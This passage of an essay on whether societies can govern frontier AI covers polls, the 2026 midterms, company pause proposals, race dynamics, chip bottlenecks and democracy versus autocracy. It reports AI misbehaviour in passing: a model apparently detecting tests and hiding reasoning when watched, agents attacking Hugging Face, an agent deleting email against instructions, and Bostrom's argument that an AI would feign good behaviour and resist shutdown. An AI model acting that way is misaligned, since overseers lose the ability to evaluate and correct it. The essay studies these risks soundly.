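According to figures in a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Almost 80% of Republicans agree. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Yet Congress has not passed a law setting safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

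As with disaster prevention, people can tell a pollster that they want rules without having to pay for them or rank them above other things they want. The elections of 3 November were a better test, because voters had to choose. Democrats took at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

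It is unclear how much AI influenced the result. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. 80,000 Hours ranks AI as only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* stresses the cost of living and the war in Iran, adding that the president's party usually loses such elections. These accounts are compatible because a voter can have several major reasons. Much of the anger was also not about catastrophe. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races. A town that bans a data centre protects its own electricity supply and scenery, but the company can train the same model somewhere else.

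Both sides had money. Leading the Future, a funding network whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million in support of light regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. The results depend on how one counts:

- Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, against ten of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were in safe seats and would have won regardless.
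- Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million on his side and lost.
- Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats with Public First's help.
- Leading the Future put more than $4.1 million into a Republican's Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won easily, and she lost.

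White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency industry's spending together with the AI industry's and finds that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Crypto supplied most of the money, including $64 million to stop a single Senate candidate in Ohio, so this result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

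Olson's theory, that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than the public, therefore explains only part of the gap between polls and policy. Advocates of regulation organised too, and outspent the network that opposed them. But opponents have the easier job, since they can win by stopping a bill at any stage. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes binding rules, can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

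80,000 Hours thinks Congress can still do a good deal in the next two years. It can attach AI measures to spending bills that a president finds hard to veto, and it can make company staff answer questions under oath. A few modest rules, such as a duty to report incidents, may have enough support to survive a veto.

### Two essays on one day

On 30 November the heads of the two companies asked for limits again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop to AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Instead he proposes a law based on five principles. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a Ukrainian site's guide to both essays, sets them out:

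1. Companies would assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it themselves, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test it, and a regulator could ban its release.
3. Independent experts would work inside each company, with the access of an employee.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
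5. A company could not train or release models above certain levels of capability until its safety measures had caught up.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before it began selling shares. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The delay's cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares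 rose 15.9% that day, but Tech Trenches notes that the company was joining major stock indexes, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

Six weeks is a modest slowdown by another measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the new speed would bring almost 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old one (2 × 46/52). Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so the true figure is probably higher. However, Amodei presents the delay as a first step, and says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

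Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level. OpenAI suggests measuring the levels by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

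OpenAI says in an essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. According to UA.News, the essay doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea". Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future that year. He dropped a planned second donation of the same size after OpenAI's employees objected.

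Critics disagree about what the companies are trying to do. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that would shut out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this argument is happening in the open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has the opposite worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it wants to lead a race towards better safety practices, but he thinks even the best practices in that race are badly inadequate, and that taking part in it speeds everyone up.

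### Who can claim what

Grace can point out that concern did build roughly as she described, spreading through arguments, letters and polls for years before the Hugging Face attack. *Warning shots*, an essay by someone who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, uses the same history to argue that no catastrophe is needed, because concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the growth came late. Nine years passed after his essay before rival companies first agreed in public to slow down, and those companies spent that time building the systems he was worried about.

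Hubinger and Shah seem to have been right that companies would react before governments did. Larsen's estimate of a less than 10% chance of a warning shot looks too low, unless he meant something much worse than a break-in. His 80% chance that people would respond by slowing down looks better, although they have slowed down only by weeks. In support of Soares's view, the attack has so far produced no new binding American rules, and the binding laws that exist came from the slower process that Grace describes. Still, some things have changed, and 80,000 Hours thinks that the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

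Whether a warning works also depends on what people had decided beforehand. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* says researchers once agreed that catching a model in deception about its own goals would be reason enough to shut everything down. When a paper reported something close to that, experts disagreed about what it meant, and nothing was shut down. The essay concludes that a warning mainly moves people who have already worked out how they would respond. Thalidomide and the *Exxon Valdez* fit that conclusion, since in both cases a bill already existed when the disaster made headlines. Amodei's five principles and the state laws could now play the same role for AI.

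It is too early to conclude that the 2026 warning failed. Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Altman and Amodei published their essays less than five months after the Hugging Face attack. But oil tankers changed very little while Congress debated the law, whereas Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as they had the year before.

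## What does the record imply for governing powerful AI?

Governing powerful AI includes slowing its development, deciding what to use it for, and reacting in time when it goes wrong. A society can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so each needs its own evidence.

### Restraint, use and reaction

Restraint means building something later, or never, even though someone could profit from it. The ozone treaty, the limits on nuclear weapons and the 1974 halt to some DNA experiments are at least partial successes, and climate policy is the largest failure. Smallpox eradication is a poorer guide to governing AI, because hardly anyone had to give up something valuable to achieve it.

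Deciding how to use AI would be hard even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an army of autonomous drones could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Countries would also have to share the benefits. The nearest precedents are the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, in which rich countries supplied themselves first, and decades of argument over who should pay to cut emissions. The fund that helped poorer countries stop using CFCs worked much better, but it only had to pay for replacing a group of chemicals.

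The best evidence on reacting in time comes from COVID-19 and the nuclear false alarms. The American officers of 1979 could check an alarm and had the authority to call it off, whereas most governments wasted the weeks they had in February 2020. It is often unclear who has the authority to halt an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines forty laws and similar instruments to find out who can order a halt and what they can halt. The EU's AI Act has a halting provision aimed at the AI system itself. At least one other law requires companies to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but doesn't let anyone order the system stopped. Utah's 2024 AI law has no halting provision.

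### AI beside ozone, climate and nuclear weapons

We can judge AI now by the same features that separated earlier successes from failures.

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Few at first, because a handful of firms made most CFCs | Many, because nearly everyone burns fuel | Nine armed states, and dozens that could build a bomb | Few now, because training needs vast data centres; more later, as it gets cheaper |
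| Gain from defecting | Small, because substitutes were close and members restricted trade with outsiders | Moderate, because fossil fuels are still cheaper for some uses | Large, because a bomb intimidates rivals, though they may retaliate | Very large, because the leader may win both markets and military power |
| Verifiability | Good, because CFCs show up in the air | Good for fuel, poor for forests and methane | Good for missiles and tests, poor for stored warheads | Good for large data centres, poor for software, which anyone can copy |
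| Substitutes | Yes, at modest cost | Good for electricity, poor for steel and farming | Partial, such as an ally's protection | Partial, because existing models stay useful but won't win a race |
| Speed | Decades, because CFCs build up slowly | Decades, because warming follows total emissions | Years to build, minutes in a crisis | Months, because companies replace their models so often |
| Chances to learn | Many, because members could tighten the limits | Some, because damage grows gradually, though part of it is permanent | Few, because one large war might be the last | Many with weak systems, perhaps none with one that escapes control |

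Restraining AI looks much harder than replacing CFCs, but one clear advantage it has over cutting emissions is that few actors need to agree. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions.

How long the number of actors stays small depends on what they must give up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by 3.5 every year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which few companies can pay. But researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so matching last year's leading model gets cheaper even as building a new leading model gets more expensive. Two governments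 and a few companies might be enough to hold back the leaders, but not everyone who could later catch up.

Nuclear weapons seem the closest precedent for powerful AI, but two differences make AI harder to govern. Governments with missiles have to fear retaliation, while a company that trains a dangerous model faces no comparable threat. A model, unlike a warhead, can also be copied onto a hard drive.

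The table's entry for verification also leaves out a large gap. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly, as the ability to attest to another party's claims about how it trained, tested and used a system. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't yet confirm that a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. It also reports that OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't judge whether it was safe.

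### Why careful companies race

Suppose two companies are equally close to building a very powerful system. Each values winning at 100, coming second at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 70 on average. If only one rushes, it is certain to finish first. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one company rushes or both do.

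| Risk of catastrophe from rushing | Both are careful | One rushes, the other is careful | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 each | 90 and 36 | 63 each |
| 40% | 70 each | 60 and 24 | 42 each |

At a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies rush. At 40%, a company does best by being careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too. If it expects the rival to rush, it will still rush, because rushing is then worth 42 and being careful only 24. The change comes at 30%, where rushing alone is worth 70, the same as when both companies are careful. Katja Grace similarly argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that racing makes little sense if the prize is likely to kill the winner, even though people call the contest an arms race.

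Companies that disagree about the danger can't rely on this. If one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 40%, the first will rush whatever happens, and the second will then rush too, even though it still puts the risk at 40%.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a more general model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which teams can go faster by spending less on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams. It can also rise when teams know how far along the others are, since a team that is just behind has the most to gain from cutting back on safety. Openness about progress can therefore make a race worse, unlike openness about whether everyone is keeping to a limit.

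Real companies behave somewhat like those in the example. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Companies could agree to slow down, but The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether American antitrust law would allow it, because the law treats competitors who jointly restrict output as a cartel.

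A pause that bound all developers might cost them little. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) expected customers to keep using existing models, so revenue would grow only slightly more slowly. The chipmakers seem to have more to lose. On the first trading day after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell by 3%, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed fears of catastrophe as unfounded. He may be right, but his company is also the kind of small, well-funded interest that Olson expected to organise first.

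### Chips that cannot train

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards. Training means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model works well. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the best models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so even an honest government couldn't prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

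Very few firms can make the necessary chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Production can involve more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 special chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The chips also have few designers. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that in 2025 four of them used about 90% of the world's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

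In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed using this bottleneck to bring about a pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and switch to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training requires. Some of these could have the weights of one approved model built into the circuits. People could keep using AI, and owners would gradually retire the older chips. Until the older chips were retired, inspectors would have to find and register nearly all of them and check that nobody was training on them.

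Fithian thinks cheating would be hard to hide. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A cheat would have to occupy an enormous data centre for months while pretending to do something else. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers add that governments deal with one another repeatedly, so a country tempted to cheat has to weigh a quick gain against losing the agreement.

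The plan's weakest point is its length. Barnett reports estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years (100,000 / 3⁵) and two after ten. Those chips would only reproduce a model that already existed. But in the fifth year, someone with 5,000 hidden chips could do work that would take 1.2 million chips today, about twelve times what Astra needed. Progress would probably slow during a pause because fewer chips would be available for experiments. Still, the researchers themselves say that how long a pause can last depends on how quickly computing needs fall, and Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

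Inference-only chips might improve today's services as well as keep them running, because models often give better answers when they run for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model which makes heavy use of inference might need only a hundredth of the training to reach the same ability, and finds that every existing legal threshold based on computing power counts training alone. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that laboratories can use inference as part of training. A chip that can't train would prevent this, but it couldn't stop people getting more out of an approved model by running it for longer.

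The inspection tools are also still in development, according to Fithian, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* leaves open whether inspectors could quickly install checks strong enough to slow training by much. Until the tools are ready, countries could rely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read code, messages and work records. They might catch small violations, but the arrangement would also expose each country's secrets to its main rival. Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because a country that reveals enough to prove it is complying can expose itself to attack.

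Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that they are off. This is easy to check, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

Gan's paper estimates how long a pause could hold if both countries kept installing ordinary chips. In its example, the weaker country starts six months behind but would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. That falls to less than six months by the end of the second year as its stock of chips grows. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice a secret effort and respond, so it needs more inspections to deter one. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving their cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it means no agreement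 works even at the start.

These numbers come from a scenario that Gan says is invented, so they are not forecasts, but they do cast doubt on plans for longer pauses. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a joint pause that lasts five years in Gan's account. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. In Gan's scenario, growth in computing power shortens the leader's time to respond, so freezing the supply of training chips should slow that decline. Starting the pause early would also help. *AI breakout time* argues that advanced models speed up work on their successors, so the further AI has developed when a pause begins, the less time a cheat needs to reach a dangerous level.

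Countries outside the agreement would need a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes letting only states with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade rules, and it could work well on countries that can't make the chips. It would give less leverage over China, which already builds the second-best type of chip-printing machine and is trying to produce the rest.

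### The case that people will fail

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous with almost any goal, because acquiring resources and stopping anyone from switching it off would help it achieve that goal. Behaving well while it was weak would also help, because people might otherwise change it. If so, years of good behaviour would not show that a system was safe, and people couldn't count on learning from small failures before a large one. In a passage quoted by MIRI, Bostrom compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", each with a separate trigger and no adult in sight.

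Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a million people could build such a weapon, and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would use it that year is 63%. If only nine governments could build it, with the same chance each, the annual chance would be about one in 100,000.

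By this standard, AI is hard to build but could become easy to use. Only a few organisations can now train a leading model, but a released model could be available to millions of people. This supports Barnett's emphasis on acting before training. But the hypothesis doesn't establish that a black ball exists, or that AI is one. The fact that no black ball has been drawn so far offers limited reassurance, for the same reason that 81 years without nuclear war do.

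Nate Soares has argued that a good outcome requires many things to go right. Somebody must solve the technical problem of controlling AI, the leading developers must have enough time, their managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and governments must not make matters worse. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. But multiplying the probabilities of such steps as if they were independent can mislead. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 11% of the time. Suppose instead that a society is equally likely to be competent, with a 97% chance at every step, or incompetent, with a 63% chance. The average chance per step is still 80%, but all ten steps succeed 37% of the time. Soares accepts that the steps are linked. He remains pessimistic because he thinks the pandemic showed which kind of society we have, but one badly handled pandemic is too little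 evidence for that conclusion.

Amodei is pessimistic because he thinks AI could go from a toy to something as capable as a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He compares the rules he wants for now to those for aircraft, and says the most powerful systems may later need treatment more like that of nuclear materials. The aircraft comparison assumes that mistakes come one at a time, so investigators can learn from a crash and change the next plane. That wouldn't work if the first serious AI failure affected everyone.

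AI might cause a disaster without outwitting anybody. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) argues that researchers pay too little attention to incompetence. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the signal that marked a model's answers as good or bad during training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep until training had finished. A director of AI safety research at Meta connected an AI agent to her email, watched it start deleting messages despite her instructions, and had to run to her computer to stop it.

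We can't tell from such stories how often companies catch their mistakes, and these two incidents did little harm. But they weaken the hopeful assumption that people will at least take obvious precautions when working with something powerful.

### The case that people will cope

People may try much harder once they feel threatened. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that societies with enough of it have made efforts on the necessary scale before, as in the public's response to COVID-19. The essay is more hopeful about rules within countries than between them, though fairly pessimistic about both. Some domestic rules would be simple. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government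 could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, Grace disputes the belief that nobody can hold back valuable technologies. She lists many that people have slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and some medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for instance, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year.

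Her list shows that restraint is possible, even with technologies that would have been worth a great deal. It is weaker evidence that restraint works in a race. Germany could close its nuclear power plants without fearing that France would use its own to dominate Europe, and strep A vaccines offered no military advantage. Some of the restraint was also local, as when Europeans avoided genetically modified crops while Americans grew them. Nuclear and biological weapons, which she also lists, are better precedents for AI, and the record of restraint with them is mixed.

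Controlling AI may also be easier than Bostrom thinks. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that useful systems may never pursue a goal single-mindedly enough to want control of everything, and that small differences between their values and ours may not be disastrous. Programs that learned to draw faces from examples almost never left out the nose, and systems that learn human values from examples may do as well. Grace acknowledges the main objection, that a system might understand what people want and only pretend to want it too, and the history of treaties can't settle whether one would.

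The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from building products and from people changing how they work. That last change can take decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric motors. Hospitals and power companies are especially slow to adopt new tools, because mistakes there can be serious and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient, for example through better cyber defence, and warn that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

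In a joint essay in November 2025, they and their critics from the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems became much more capable. They also agreed that a very strong form of AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon such systems will arrive and how quickly they would affect the world.

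Slow adoption is good evidence about some dangers, such as sudden mass unemployment, but it offers less protection against what happens inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by customers such as hospitals made no difference. AI companies also face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, and Amodei says that models already write most of the code at the major ones.

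### What follows from past failures

Past failures give the strongest reason to expect difficulty in deciding how to use AI. Governments have repeatedly struggled to share costs and benefits with other countries, even when they understood the problem and had years to work on it. The same could happen with AI even if it is not unusually fast or hard to control. Past failures also give good reason to doubt that competitors will restrain themselves voluntarily. The only assumption needed is that a company would lose business by holding back alone, and companies themselves say this.

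The record is less decisive on binding restraint between countries. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent, but a few governments control the supply of AI chips, and no one ever had such control over coal. The pessimistic case also depends on an assumption about how difficult restraint would be, for instance that efficient training will let cheats escape before inspectors have good tools. That is plausible, and engineers can test it. Barnett separates losses that governments could undo from those they could not. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them, and voters can reduce the influence of AI companies, but it would be almost impossible to take back a more efficient training method or a dangerous model that someone has released. Mistakes that are so hard to undo leave little room for the slow learning that eventually worked against smallpox.

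Whether governments can react in time depends on how fast the dangers grow. The binding laws that followed the 2023 warnings took between two and four years to come into force. That would be tolerable if dangers grew as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but far too slow in Gan's example, where the agreement fails once the leader has less than about seven months to answer a secret advance. Governments could prepare for a violation by agreeing beforehand on what counts as one, who confirms it and what happens next, much as the ozone treaty's members settled in advance how to tighten their limits.

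## Would fewer decision-makers, or help from AI, do better?

The case for letting one capable person or a small group decide starts out weak, because individuals handle rare dangers poorly too. But a ruler who needs nobody's agreement can act at once, whereas laws take years and governments quarrel. Famine is a good test of whether that speed helps, since governments of every kind have faced it and can usually prevent it by acting in time.

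### Famine and the vote

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but by his account none after independence. China was doing better economically in many ways, yet nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958–61. Famine victims are mostly poor people who can't afford food, so a government can prevent deaths by giving them paid work. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but elected ones can lose office over it, and a free press makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know.

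Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, accepts much of this but thinks India did have a famine, in Bihar in 1966–67. Farm labourers in the worst-hit areas were living on about 1,210 calories a day, while people with land to cultivate had 1,840. The death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, compared with a normal rate of about 10. If the records are right, that comes to nearly 200,000 extra deaths in a state of some 50 million people. Sen never defined famine precisely, so his defenders can say that Bihar's wasn't substantial, but that defence makes his claim harder to test.

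The definition of democracy can also be stretched. Crooted Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counted Zimbabwe as a democracy for Sen's theory, because its newspapers would have reported a famine and Robert Mugabe supposedly couldn't go on ruling against the people's wishes. Mugabe lost the first round of the 2008 presidential election but stayed in power until 2017.

Sudan is a more serious problem for Sen's argument. It had competitive elections and a free press when a terrible famine struck the south in 1986–89. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that southerners had too few seats in the national assembly and that the press largely ignored them. People who aren't hungry have to pay for relief, so an elected government has less reason to act when the victims are a minority that few other voters care about.

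A willing government can also fail to prevent a famine, as Malawi's did in 2002. The country had a free press and several political parties, and its leaders were paying close attention to food. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) blames the famine mainly on the weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

A weaker version of Sen's claim is consistent with these cases. No democracy has had a famine nearly as large as China's, though elections and newspapers don't guarantee that a government will feed everyone.

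### Hunger where the harvest was best

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) put the famine's death toll between 16.5 and 45 million. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the grain, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person.

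Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Imagine two districts with equal populations. The state expects 200 units of grain from the fertile one and 120 from the poor one, and plans to leave each with 110, so it sets quotas of 90 and 10. Bad weather then cuts both harvests by a fifth, to 160 and 96. The state still collects 90 and 10, which leaves the fertile district with 70 and the poor one with 86. If each district needs 75 to survive, people starve in the fertile one, although the two districts together have enough grain for everyone.

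Meng and colleagues estimate that these rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths. The central government couldn't adjust them quickly, partly because news travelled slowly through a weak administration and partly because of political tensions. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the government's policies in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao had him dismissed, which gave other officials a reason not to criticise the policies. After the disaster, in a speech that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, Mao said, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

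Infectious disease usually kills many famine victims, but it killed relatively few in China, partly because the same government had earlier run public health campaigns. A dictatorship can carry out a sound policy very effectively, but this one also carried out a disastrous policy for three years, with no opposition or free press to force a correction.

### Other disasters, and COVID-19

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared deaths from disasters such as earthquakes and storms in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, reviewed later research and also concluded that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability.

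Democracies tend to be richer and better run than autocracies, so it is hard to tell how much democracy itself helps in a disaster. It seems to help mainly where officials are competent and honest. Where they aren't, disasters may affect more people in democracies than in autocracies.

Gabriel Cepaluni and colleagues found that more democratic countries reported more deaths per person in the first hundred days of the pandemic. But governments that control the press can also manipulate the number of deaths they report. Susumu Annaka's 2021 analysis suggested that autocracies' apparent advantage had more to do with how openly countries publish data than with how they are governed. Vageesh Jain and colleagues used excess deaths instead of reported deaths and found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries, though they could compare only 78 countries because many others, including many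 autocracies, lack good enough records.

How well China handled the pandemic depends on the period and data chosen. Its lockdowns kept deaths very low for almost three years. It then dropped most restrictions in December 2022, soon after street protests, although many of its oldest people weren't fully vaccinated. The authorities reported about 83,000 deaths in hospitals by early February, while Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months. Democracies can undercount too. WHO put India's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 4.7 million, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence either way on whether fewer decision-makers do better.

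### Why private good sense may not carry over

People are competent in their own affairs largely because they learn of their mistakes quickly and suffer the consequences. A homeowner who hires a bad roofer gets wet in the next storm and has to pay for the repair. Power over others weakens both the feedback and the consequences. An official who sets a grain quota too high doesn't go hungry himself, and he hears about the harvest months later from subordinates whose careers depend on good news. Elections and newspapers restore some of the feedback and some of the consequences.

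An autocrat can do more good or more harm than other leaders. He can ignore a lobby that would block a levee, and he can plan beyond the next election if he expects to stay in power, but nothing ensures that he will use this freedom well. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, and found that the change of leader affected economic growth in autocracies but not noticeably in democracies.

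That is a bad trade-off when a single terrible decision could be the last. If one ruler in ten is reckless, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten successive rulers will be. The same objection applies to the stronger world government that Bostrom thinks some inventions might require. During COVID-19, people in Britain could see that South Korea was doing better, but people under a world government would have no other government's results to show them that its policy was failing.

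### Keeping score

A less drastic approach is to leave the decision with many people and help them make it well. Yang and Sandberg argue that researchers who study catastrophe focus too much on coordination and too little on processing information. Groups often include someone who knows what is coming, as in the disaster game with the "Safe" and "Danger" buttons, but fail to use what that person knows.

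Forecasting tournaments try to find such people by scoring participants' forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

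From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether a country would leave the euro. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Tetlock and Mellers's team picked out the best 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them to work in groups. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that better methods of combining forecasts probably accounted for much of the superforecasters' often-claimed 30% lead over intelligence analysts with access to secrets.

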